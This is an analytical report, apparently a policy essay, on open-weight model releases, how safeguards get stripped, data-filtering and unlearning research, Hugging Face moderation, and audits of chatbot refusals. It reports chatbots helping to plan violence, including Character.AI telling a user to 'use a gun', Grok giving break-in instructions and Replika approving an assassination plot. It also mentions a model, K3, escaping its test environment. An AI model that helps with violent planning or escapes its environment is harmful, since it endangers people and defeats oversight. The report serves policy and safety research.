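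A new release can also be easier to use without being more capable. It might come ready to run on a phone, or handle a language that earlier models handled badly. Someone who would never have gone to the trouble of setting up an older model could then use the new one. This weakens the claim that attackers already have what they need, because most of the people in the known cases used whatever was easiest to get.

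The argument from availability therefore supports releasing gpt-oss fairly well, at least in biology, because OpenAI compared the model with named rivals. It does not support the first release at a new level of capability, such as K3's in hacking. It is also weaker than it looks when many developers use it in turn, because the thousands of stripped models now on Hugging Face, which make each new one less important, exist because developers kept publishing weights.

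### The case for and against openness

Supporters of open weights first argue that they make research possible. Some studies of how models work internally need the weights, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The Drexel study would have been impossible without public weights. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not inspect K3 or run it themselves in the days between its launch and the release of its weights.

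A critic could accept all this but argue that only researchers, not the general public, need access. A developer could give the weights to universities under contract, which would cover much of the research. But the developer would then choose who examines its work, and might leave out its harshest critics. Research is a strong reason to allow some form of outside access, but a weaker reason to let everyone download the weights.

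Privacy is harder to provide without open weights. The therapist on the forum for people who run their own models needed to keep patients' words away from any company. A hosted service can promise to store nothing, but its customers have to trust that promise. Running the model on a private computer removes the need for that trust. It also protects someone planning an attack, and no version of the technology can give the therapist this privacy while denying it to an attacker. The argument for openness here is that people with ordinary reasons for privacy must vastly outnumber attackers. The argument against it is stronger the more a company would have noticed of an attacker's planning on a hosted service.

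The argument from national independence became more concrete in 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) observed that K3 arrived a month after the US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A foreign hospital or ministry that depends on a hosted American model could lose it overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Published weights remove that risk, although the country still relies on someone else to train the next model. They also make it harder for the US to restrict foreign models. In July, Feng (2026) described in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* an argument in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models, but a ban would not delete the copies that people already have.

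Openness may also spread power. A developer who works on removing refusals told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever". Tse and colleagues argue more mildly that open weights let smaller companies and poorer countries compete and have a say. The hardware K3 needs limits both this benefit and the danger. Few individuals can run the model, so publishing it mostly gives power to companies and institutions with large computers, though they are still a wider group than one developer.

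Companies on both sides of the debate over publishing weights have a commercial interest in it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines and spread it further. The same article quotes Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models, calling a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape".

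Opponents of a release rely on two premises, one of which is that it cannot be undone. This is true and undisputed. How much it matters depends on how likely the developer is to discover something later that would make it regret the release. K3's escape from its test environment suggests that such discoveries are common with new models.

The other premise, that openness gives up oversight that would have prevented harm, is less certain. A company that never reads its flagged conversations loses no oversight when it can no longer see them, and OpenAI's ban did not stop the Tumbler Ridge shooter. Still, for ordinary violence, losing oversight may matter more than losing refusals. Much of the information a chatbot would refuse to give is easy to find elsewhere, but a conversation in which someone describes his plan may be the only warning anyone gets.

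One argument for open weights applies better to hacking than to violence. Moonshot says that open models help organisations find and repair flaws in their own software, so defenders gain along with attackers. People can't remove their vulnerability to knives in the same way. The police could use a model stripped of its safeguards to imagine how an attack might unfold, as Hunter suggested, and safety companies could use one to train filters, but neither would need the weights to be public.

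### Full, delayed, gated or hosted only

A developer can publish the weights on the first day (a full release), host the model first and publish the weights later (a delayed release), give the weights only to approved recipients (a gated release), or keep the model on its own servers permanently.

| Release | What outsiders gain | What the developer keeps | Main weakness for violent planning |
|---|---|---|---|
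| Full | Research, privacy and independence at once | Nothing beyond its own hosted copy | Problems found later cannot be fixed in other copies |
| Delayed | The same, some weeks or months later | A period of logs, updates and the option not to publish | A short delay reveals little |
| Gated | Research and some independence for those approved | A list of recipients and a contract with each | One leak turns it into a full release |
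| Hosted only | Use of the model, with any outside testing on the developer's terms | Filtering, logs, bans and withdrawal | Protects people only if the developer uses these powers |

Casper and colleagues favour research into staged releases, because partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Moonshot staged its releases this way. It hosted K3 for about eleven days before releasing the weights, and planned to release the weights of K3.1 Pro about twelve days after its launch. That was long enough for two governments to run a few preliminary hacking tests, but far too short to learn anything about violence from real use, because the mass shooters in the Rockefeller Institute's study planned for about ten months on average.

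A longer delay before publishing the weights would help only if the developer used the time to look for dangers and was willing to cancel the release. The developer could remove the refusals from a copy of the model and test it, and search the chat logs for people with violent plans to see how often the refusals failed. Moonshot announced the publication date for K3's weights when it launched the model, which made changing its plans more awkward.

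Gating works for a small number of recipients but becomes unreliable as the number grows. If each of 200 approved laboratories had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%, compared with about 10% for ten laboratories. Requiring people to log in before downloading is weaker still. The Drexel study notes that third parties re-upload models without the original login requirement, so later users can avoid it.

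The best choice depends on the model. A very large model that few people can run poses little direct risk of ordinary violence, so its developer should decide mainly on evidence about biological and hacking risks. For a small model that clearly outperforms those already available with their safeguards removed, it would be worth delaying publication to offer it only as a hosted service for several months and run a worst-case test. If it only matches them, withholding it would protect almost nobody.

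Keeping a model hosted makes sense only if the developer intends to supervise its use. If the developer sells access to operators of lightly moderated chatbots, the public loses the research and privacy that open weights would provide, and a man planning to kill his manager can still get help without anyone noticing.

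## Limiting misuse once the weights are public

A developer can make a model's weights less useful to an attacker only before publishing them, by changing what the model knows or how easily other people can alter it. After publication, the companies that distribute copies have most of the remaining control over who gets one.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a model whose refusals have been removed can output everything it was trained to withhold. With data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material before pre-training, so anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to train it on new text.

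In the main experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of weapons-relevant biology out of models by filtering their training data. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In the strictest version, they removed all flagged documents. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents used in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

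The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), filtering out one kind of text for some of them. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained these models on the kind of text they had left out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, using 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

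Three hundred million tokens is the length of a few thousand books, but it is less than 1/1,800 of the text the models were originally trained on. Restoring filtered knowledge is therefore much harder than removing refusals, but it requires far less text than training a model from scratch. It also has to be done only once because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can alter a model and publish it for people who could never have altered it themselves.

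The models in the experiment were also weak. The unfiltered model answered only half of the multiple-choice questions on weapons-related biology correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether a much larger model could work out some of the missing facts from the remaining text. They add that the filter removed many harmless documents.

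Later work on filtering has given mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective, though developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to say exactly why. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models trained on proteins instead of text worse at tasks involving viruses, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but the protection of open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

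### Removing knowledge and resisting modification

Developers have to plan filtering before the most expensive stage of training, but they can apply knowledge removal, usually called unlearning, to a finished model. One common method trains the model to treat a chosen subject as noise without changing how it handles other subjects. This is inexpensive, and the results look good until someone tampers with the model. In a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effects of such methods. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge more than it removes it.

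Modification-resistant training tries to keep a model's safeguards in place when someone trains it further. In one version, the developer disturbs the model's internal workings during training to try to bring out harmful behaviour, and teaches it to behave safely anyway. Most attempts have failed under later testing. O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred training steps. They left one well-known method out of their comparison because, in earlier tests, it had resisted further training poorly and damaged the model's fluency.

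A newer approach filters the training data and also tries to make the model resist relearning what was removed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this method with three alternatives by measuring how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one.

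The table shows their results for the largest models. The middle columns give the increase in error on test questions, measured before the attack. A large increase is good for medicine, the unwanted subject, and bad for biology, which the researchers wanted to keep.

| Method | Added error, medicine | Added error, biology | Tokens needed to catch up | Compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
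| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering, then knowledge removal | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Filtering individual words | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
| Filtering plus suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million | 20 times |

Knowledge removal looked like the best method before the attack because it left the model worst at medicine. But undoing it took about one-fourteenth as much training as undoing suppression. A developer who tests only the version it plans to publish, without attacking it, could easily choose the wrong safeguard.

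The advantage of suppression over filtering grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. That is encouraging, because most safeguards have to work on models hundreds of times larger. But on actual medical questions, suppression had lost its lead over word-level filtering by the end of a longer attack. That attack used 2.09 million tokens, only about one ten-thousandth of the amount of text used to train the model.

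The first row also complicates the encouraging result from *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues found in that paper that filtering withstood training on 300 million tokens, but in the first row's experiment a filtered model matched an unfiltered one after only 100,000, about the length of a novel. That experiment measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which can improve partly because the model picks up their style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions. How durable filtering appears therefore depends a great deal on what the tester counts as recovery.

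### Why violence is harder to filter than biology

These experiments all dealt with specialised knowledge. Researchers can find much of it with a list of technical terms, because a word like "pathogen" seldom appears in a recipe or a football report. The information a man would need to attack a manager he resents is scattered through ordinary writing, from novels to bus timetables. If a filter were strict enough to remove it, the model could not discuss a crime film or help a teacher organise a school trip.

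Filtering and suppression also damage a model's knowledge of related subjects, even in a favourable case. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering whole documents damaged biology about a third as much as medicine, while suppression damaged it about a seventh as much. That case is favourable because biology is a fairly small subject, whereas the subjects closest to violent planning include history, news, law, sport and most of daily life.

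A more serious problem is that attackers can supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone provided it, for instance through a search tool. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both supplied information and trained the model further. Filtering is still useful against biological weapons despite this gap, but someone planning a workplace shooting normally already knows the building and his manager's habits, and wants help putting a plan together. That help draws on the same planning ability that makes a chatbot useful for ordinary tasks such as organising a wedding.

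Filtering probably does little about encouragement either, because a chatbot doesn't need rare facts to flatter a man about his plan for revenge. Casper and colleagues find that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to refuse. Bengio and colleagues likewise think filtering may work better against help with weapon development than against offensive text.

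Homemade bombs are a partial exception, because making one takes some specialised knowledge. A developer could remove bomb-making manuals and attackers' manifestos from the training data with little effect on other users. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well this would hold up. Adam Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2026) reports that in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models refused most requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Filtering would therefore add most where refusal training is already strongest. It would still be worth doing, because a model whose refusals have been removed may still lack the filtered knowledge.

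Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, admit that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. They suggest the developer of a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. This might work for virology, where the people who need the knowledge mostly work in laboratories, but it does not work for violence, because the people who need to know about doors, crowds and opening hours don't belong to any one profession.

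Hadley would prefer refusal to be so tied to a model's abilities that removing it destroys them. This would work better against violent planning than filtering does, because it doesn't depend on the model being ignorant, but he says no open-weight developer has convincingly shown how to do it. Tse and colleagues describe a related idea, in which the developer trains selected abilities into separate modules and withholds them at release. So far this has worked only at small scale and, like filtering, it requires a dangerous ability that can be separated from the useful ones.

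Some of the gap comes from AI companies' priorities. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that these companies should give conventional attacks about as much weight as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and should hire terrorism experts. Such experts could at least identify which manuals and manifestos to leave out of training data, though the rest of what an attacker needs to know would still be widely available.

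### What distributors can see and do

Because the weights themselves can't be made safe against use in ordinary violence, the companies that pass models on to users matter more. Tse and colleagues call distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models the main remaining ways to limit misuse after publication. These companies differ a good deal in what they can do.

| Distributor | What it can see | What it can do | Main weakness |
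|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Uploaders' accounts, files, descriptions, download counts | Remove, label or hide a model; restrict access; suspend an uploader | Cannot see what anyone does with a downloaded file |
| Cloud host that runs the model for customers | Customers' accounts and, if it keeps them, their messages | Refuse stripped models, filter answers, check and ban customers | Customers can go to another host |
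| Cloud host that rents out machines | Customers' identity, payments and computing use | Check customers, end a contract | May not know which model is running |
| Seller of a stripped model as a service | Users' accounts, payments and messages | Everything the operator of a hosted chatbot can do | The absence of refusals is what it sells |
| App store | The app, its description, its developer, complaints | Reject the app, set an age limit, remove it | Sees no conversations, and an app may fetch its model from elsewhere |

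Cloud hosts have the most influence over the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because a lone attacker could not run them at home. Hadley argues that hosts are well placed to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. A host could ask such a customer who its users are, whether they have to log in, and who reads complaints. An honest security firm could easily answer these questions. The checks would not affect an attacker running a small model on their own laptop, and a small model would be enough for most kinds of violence.

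Hadley's main fear is that a seller in a permissive country will offer a leading model, stripped of its safeguards, to anyone with an account. Customers would then not need hardware that could run the model themselves. The seller could read conversations and ban a customer who was planning a murder, but it would have attracted customers by promising not to interfere. Pressure would have to come from companies the seller depends on, such as its cloud host or payment processor.

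App stores have received much less attention. A store can remove an app that advertises an unrestricted chatbot. It has weaker grounds for removing a general-purpose app that runs whatever model the user downloads, because such an app also has legitimate uses, such as helping a therapist protect patients' privacy.

In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examined how mistakes by distributors, developers and governments might contribute to such an event. Stephen Casper and Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, are among its authors. The paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might happen. Its attention to distributors' choices improves on the common assumption that nobody has any control over a model after publication. But its predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical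 terrorism, not shootings or stabbings. No known violent attack has been traced to a repository's decision to host a model.

### Hugging Face's rules and their enforcement

Hugging Face matters more than any other repository because it hosts most stripped models. Its content policy restricts "Terrorist Content or Content that glorifies violence, suffering, or humiliation", according to the text collected by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. This rule is easy to apply to a manifesto but much harder to apply to model weights, because they are numbers that produce such content only when someone prompts the model.

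An August 2026 version of the policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, also tells uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their content could be used to generate "pro-terror material". Because this clause concerns what a model could do, whatever its maker intended, it would, read literally, cover thousands of stripped models and perhaps many ordinary ones. But ConductAtlas lists the duty as one for Australian users, so it may not bind anyone else.

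Hugging Face's rule on hacking forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in early October the company took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The uploader had openly marketed the stripped version for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other models stayed up, including another stripped GLM-5.3 that, by the uploader's account, refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other people had advertised for attacks also remained. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

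Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, say the company let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after safety evaluations. These precautions did not stop other people from removing the model's safeguards once they had the weights.

One removal doesn't show how Hugging Face generally behaves, and this one concerned hacking, not violence. But it suggests that an uploader's choice of words can matter more than what the model does. The two GLM-5.3 versions may have been equally willing to help with an attack, but only one had the attack in its name. A rule based on purpose would work even less well for violence, because someone who removes a model's safeguards has no reason to advertise it for school shootings when it will answer questions about them anyway.

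Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* notes that moderation gets harder as models can produce more varied content, but the company has options between removing a model and leaving it alone. In an older statement, it listed several for models that users flag as high-risk, such as showing them less prominently, asking the owner to make them private, or restricting who can download them. It also has a "not for all audiences" label, which produces a warning that visitors can click past. The label may help a parent or a careless business, but it will not deter someone who was looking for exactly that model.

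Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face, and the site's *Moderation* page explains that a report opens a public discussion. This makes moderation more accountable, but it also alerts the uploader, and anyone else who might want a copy, that the model could soon be removed.

### Few uploaders, most of the downloads

Downloads of stripped models are concentrated in far fewer accounts than the models themselves, so removal may be more feasible than the number of models suggests. The Drexel study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, traced its modified models to 1,303 accounts. The five most popular accounts supplied 60.6% of the recorded downloads, and the top ten supplied 76.8%. One account, apparently run by a single person, had uploaded 1,593 repositories and supplied more than a fifth of all downloads.

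A repository that wanted to make models stripped of their safeguards harder to get could therefore start with a handful of accounts. It could also test the few hundred most downloaded models and ignore the thousands that hardly anybody uses. Testing would let the repository measure what a model will do instead of having to judge what its uploader intended.

Removal would still reduce downloads by less than these percentages suggest, because people would look for other copies. If Hugging Face removed the stripped models of the top five accounts and four-fifths of their users found a replacement, total downloads would fall by about 12%, not 61%. If half found one, the fall would be about 30%. The people who gave up would mostly be the least determined. This limits what removal can achieve, though perhaps less for violence than for organised crime, since most of the attackers in the known cases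 used whatever chatbot was easiest to access.

Suspending whole accounts would also hurt honest users. At least one leading uploader became popular by converting both ordinary and stripped models into versions that run on home computers. Removing only the stripped models would take more work but would keep the ordinary ones available.

### Mirrors, research and private copies

The best evidence against relying on removal comes from image models. In May 2025, Civitai, a website for sharing them, announced that it would ban models depicting real people, after pressure from its payment processors. Users organised to save the models before they disappeared and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

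Civitai gave uploaders some notice, which left people time to make copies. A repository could avoid that mistake by restricting access first and explaining afterwards. The models also moved to a larger and better-known site. That would be difficult if the largest site for text models removed a model, since the Drexel study describes the alternatives as far less widely used. Copies would survive on those sites, but fewer people would come across them.

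Re-uploading also weakens milder measures. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions attached to an original model often disappear from the versions others upload. Researchers are developing methods for identifying which model a copy descends from, which could help a repository recognise copies of models it has already removed. People can defeat these methods with some effort, so they work better against casual copying than against a committed uploader.

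A second objection is that stripped models have legitimate uses. The developer of a widely used tool for removing refusals says that most of the demand comes from research, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Download counts cannot confirm this because they do not record why people download the files. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that the models help professionals look for vulnerabilities but thinks that giving them to everyone creates obvious risks. Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics, said in the same report that the benefits do not make up for the danger.

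Research on violence has depended on these models as well. The two stripped models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot came from mainstream repositories. If those sites had deleted every such model, the organisation would have had to make its own or leave out its most alarming result. But neither the pilot nor the Drexel study depended on anonymous access to the models. A repository could require an identity check and a stated purpose, whereas visitors to one of the GLM-5.3 versions only have to tick a box. This would inconvenience some researchers and exclude a few who have good reasons for anonymity. It would also leave a record of who had downloaded each model, which could matter if one of those people later came to the attention of the police.

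Distributors cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded, and those people can keep and share them indefinitely. But a person who first thinks of attacking his workplace next year has probably not yet downloaded a model stripped of its safeguards, and whether he ever does may depend on how easily he can find one.

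## Setting the safeguards around a hosted chatbot

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the service at any time. It chooses which model answers, which filters check the conversation, what hidden instructions the model receives and what character it plays. It also decides whether the chatbot can search the web, remember earlier conversations or check a user's age. Each choice can make the chatbot more or less useful to a man planning to kill his manager, and nearly every restriction also hinders people with no such plan.

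### The McGill audit

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), from McGill University in Montreal, provides the most detailed evidence on these choices. The researchers tested the ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI apps in May and June 2026, along with the APIs of the first three, since Meta had no public API. A language model played the user and pursued ten harmful goals in conversations of up to 20 turns. It attempted each goal three times in English and three times in French, which made 60 conversations per app or API and 420 in total. The simulated user was determined and knew something about overcoming refusals, so the results don't describe what a naive person would get by simply asking.

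The goals covered six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online safety bill: fake intimate images, bullying of children, self-harm by children, hatred, incitement to violence, and violent extremism. Four of the ten goals concerned violence or extremism: planning an attack on a public venue, making an explosive, recruiting people to an extremist cause, and planning a mass-casualty attack.

Another language model, from a company outside the test, graded each reply. It recorded whether the chatbot had refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rated how convincing and how specific the reply was, each from 1 to 5. The score was

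(1 − refused) × (convincing + specific − 2) / 8

so any refusal scored 0 and the fullest help scored 1. The chatbot failed if any reply reached 0.75, which takes a 4 on both scales, or a 5 and a 3. That is a much higher bar than supplying a map, but the grader did not check whether the advice would work.

| Chatbot | Failures by API | Failures in the app | Model behind the API | Model behind the app |
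|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Flash (60%), 3.1 Flash-Lite (40%) |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% | GPT-5.3-chat | GPT-5.3-mini (93%), GPT-5.5 (7%) |
| Claude | 2% | 7% | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% | None | Not visible to the testers |

The 7% failure rate for Claude's app combines the separate rates for English (10%) and French (3%), which together make four failures in 60 conversations. All four involved fake intimate images, so the app had no failures in its 24 conversations about violence and extremism. With a sample that small, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 12%. In a policy memo, Steel and colleagues slightly overstate the result by writing that Claude refused every version of the request.

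The published results on violence are less complete for the other products. Meta AI failed three times, twice over fake images, so it failed at most once in its 24 conversations about violence and extremism. Gemini's API failed in eight of nine English conversations about extremism. The audit gives no separate figure for violence for ChatGPT, but subtracting its results for fake images and bullying leaves failures in 25 of 48 conversations through the API and 13 of 48 in the app. Both sets include conversations about self-harm and hatred, so they give only a rough idea of how ChatGPT handles violence.

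Repeating a test often changed the result. In half of Gemini's combinations of goal, language and route, and in 35% of ChatGPT's, the safeguards failed in some runs but not in others. An operator who tries a dangerous request once and gets a refusal therefore learns little about how the chatbot will respond to the next user.

### Choosing the model

ChatGPT's failure rate was 24 points lower in the app than through the API, but the app's filters may not explain the difference. In 93% of cases, the testers' free account got GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model than the one they reached through the API. The testers also never saw a filter block a ChatGPT conversation.

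The smaller model may have refused more often, or it may have been worse at giving harmful help. The grading rewards specific and convincing answers, so a weak model can score below 0.75 without refusing anything. Invisible filters could also have contributed. Steel and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate these explanations. Doing so would require sending the same conversations to the same model by both routes, which OpenAI could do easily but an outsider with a free account cannot.

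The same problem affects their harsher conclusion that Gemini's app adds essentially no protection. The app served a lighter model 40% of the time, and if that model was easier to overcome, the app's safeguards could have been making up for it. Only Claude ran the same model by both routes, and it failed so rarely that its app had almost no room to improve on it.

For an operator renting a model, the API figures matter most, because they show roughly how the model will behave if the operator adds no safeguards. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so strong refusals don't require a company's largest system. They may cost more, though, as the audit's API bill was $17 for Claude, $17 for ChatGPT and $1 for Gemini. A company choosing on price alone would have picked Gemini, which failed in 37 conversations, while Claude failed in one. The audit did not test harmless requests,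 so it is unclear whether Claude also turned away more honest users.

The choice also needs repeating whenever the developer updates the model. Google replaced Gemini 3 Flash with 3.5 Flash during the audit, and the testers ran everything again. The overall failure rate rose only from 58% to 62%, but failures on self-harm fell from 10 in 12 to 4 in 12, while failures on extremism in English rose from 4 in 9 to 8 in 9. An overall safety score can hide changes like these, so an operator worried about violence should not rely on one. The extremism result doesn't prove that the new model was worse, because chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in eight.

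### Filtering requests and answers

An input filter checks what the user writes before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer. Meta AI's filter was by far the most active in the audit, blocking 52 of 60 conversations (87%). A block ended the conversation, so all three of Meta AI's failures must have come from the other eight. Eight conversations are far too few to judge the model behind the filter, but they give no reason to think the model itself was cautious.

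The filter mostly stopped conversations at their opening messages, which were harmless, and often locked the account for 24 hours. A filter that blocks harmless first questions will keep out attackers, but also students and anyone else who asks the same thing. Meta checks for bots, so its systems may have been reacting to the testers' automated browser rather than to the messages. In that case, a human attacker might have got further.

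Output filters work only if they act before the user reads the answer. In *Killer Apps*, a test of ten consumer chatbots, Character.AI named suitable weapons to a user who had expressed hatred of healthcare executives. Its notice that it had filtered the content appeared below the answer, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. Holding each answer until a filter has checked it would fix this, but users would wait slightly longer for every reply.

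Better filters exist, but they are expensive. Anthropic runs filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers on its own service, and Steel and colleagues report that testing them took 405 people and $95,000 in rewards for finding weaknesses. Anthropic developed them mainly to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Ordinary violence is harder to filter because a hunter and a murderer can ask the same question about a rifle.

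### Meta AI's two scores

Meta AI gave help in 97% of its responses in *Killer Apps* but failed in 5% of McGill's conversations about half a year later. Differences between the two tests could explain part of this gap. *Killer Apps* counted shop locations and building maps as help, while McGill required a convincing and specific answer to a plainly harmful goal. McGill also covered subjects other than violence.

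But the other products in both tests changed much less. Claude's rate fell from 31% to 7%. ChatGPT and Gemini each helped in more than half of their *Killer Apps* responses, and their apps failed in 38% and 67% of McGill's conversations, respectively. If the stricter definition of help explained most of Meta AI's 92-point fall, Gemini's rate should have dropped sharply too.

Meta AI had changed in the meantime. After *Killer Apps*, Meta told CNN that it had taken steps to fix the problem, according to Engadget. On 8 April 2026, Meta announced a new model in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). The model replaced Llama 4 in the Meta AI app, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026), and also powered the meta.ai website, according to Notebookcheck (2026). McGill tested that website a few weeks later. Steel and colleagues still describe the underlying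 model as Llama, though they could not observe it.

The filter is the most likely explanation for the low second score, because it ended 52 of the 60 conversations. It is unclear whether Meta built the filter in response to *Killer Apps*, introduced it with the new model or had it earlier. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* focuses on chemical, biological and cyber risks and on loss of control over the model, and treats broader content safety as a separate matter.

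The 5% therefore doesn't show that Meta AI had become safe with users like the one in *Killer Apps*, who dropped hints and then asked where to buy a weapon. A filter might stop him at his first angry message, or it might let through an ordinary question about a shop. Sending the original questions to the current product would settle this within a day or two.

### My AI and ChatGPT

Snapchat's My AI refused more often than ChatGPT in *Killer Apps*. If both ran the same model, the difference would be good evidence that Snap's own safeguards increased refusals, but it is unclear which model My AI used.

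The Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) says in a legal complaint that My AI relies on OpenAI's technology, but Snap (2024) had announced that Google's Gemini would power some of its features. My AI may have used both.

ChatGPT and Gemini each helped more than half the time in their own apps. So whichever company supplied the model, My AI seems to have been more cautious than the supplier's own product. Snap's safeguards are a plausible reason. Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements*, published six weeks after My AI launched, describes adding protections because users had tricked the chatbot into breaking the rules. My AI can also temporarily suspend a user when it detects abuse, according to Common Sense Media's *My AI*. But nobody outside Snap can tell how much of the difference came from these measures rather than the model.

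### Hidden instructions and characters

Before the user writes anything, the model receives hidden instructions on how to behave, called a system prompt. These are the easiest safeguard to change. For example, an operator can instruct the model to consider the whole conversation before answering a question about weapons. Such changes take effect immediately, even if they are badly written.

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and gave users instructions for breaking into a named man's home and assaulting him. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code and instructions around the chatbot. It said the update was independent of the underlying model and had been live for 16 hours. If that account is right, the same model was much safer before the update, and a refusal rate measured through the API is not really a minimum for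 the products built on it, as Steel and colleagues suggest, because an operator's own instructions can make a model worse.

Other evidence about Grok concerns different harms. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that in January 2026 people used Grok to make millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. This serious failure of runtime safeguards supports calling Grok lightly moderated, at least for images. It doesn't show how often Grok helps with violent planning, which neither *Killer Apps* nor the McGill audit tested. GAO got an attack plan from Grok, but it also got one from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

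A persona is a set of instructions that gives the chatbot a character. In *Killer Apps*, Character.AI was using the persona of Gojo Satoru, a fighter from a Japanese cartoon series, when it told a user to find the head of a health insurance company and "use a gun". It also suggested physically assaulting a politician, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. In another conversation, it gave the address of a political party's headquarters and asked whether the user was "planning a little raid", Engadget reported.

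Talking about fighting is in character for a fighter persona, so training a model to stay in character can discourage it from refusing. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also found characters on Character.AI modelled on real serial killers and school shooters, and says thousands of people have engaged with such chatbots.

In its reply to *Killer Apps*, Character.AI pointed to the "prominent disclaimers" in and around its products. A disclaimer may help a user who has forgotten that the character is invented, but not one who knows this and enjoys the encouragement. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after months of talking to a companion chatbot. That case shows how much influence such a character can have, though it did not involve violence against others.

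Replika, which offers users a single long-term companion, was involved in one of the earliest known cases of a chatbot encouraging an attacker. On Christmas Day 2021, a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. A British court heard in 2023 that he had told his Replika companion about the plan and that it had replied approvingly. The models behind Replika have changed a lot since 2021, so the case is little evidence of how the product behaves today.

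More than one company's chatbots behave this way. Steel and colleagues cite a study of about 17,000 conversations with companion chatbots, which found that the chatbots "played along" with the great majority of sexual or violent messages. The audit itself left out Character.AI, Replika and Grok because they had fewer users than the four it tested. This is reasonable for a study of what most Canadians use, but it means the most careful test of apps skipped the ones with the most worrying records.

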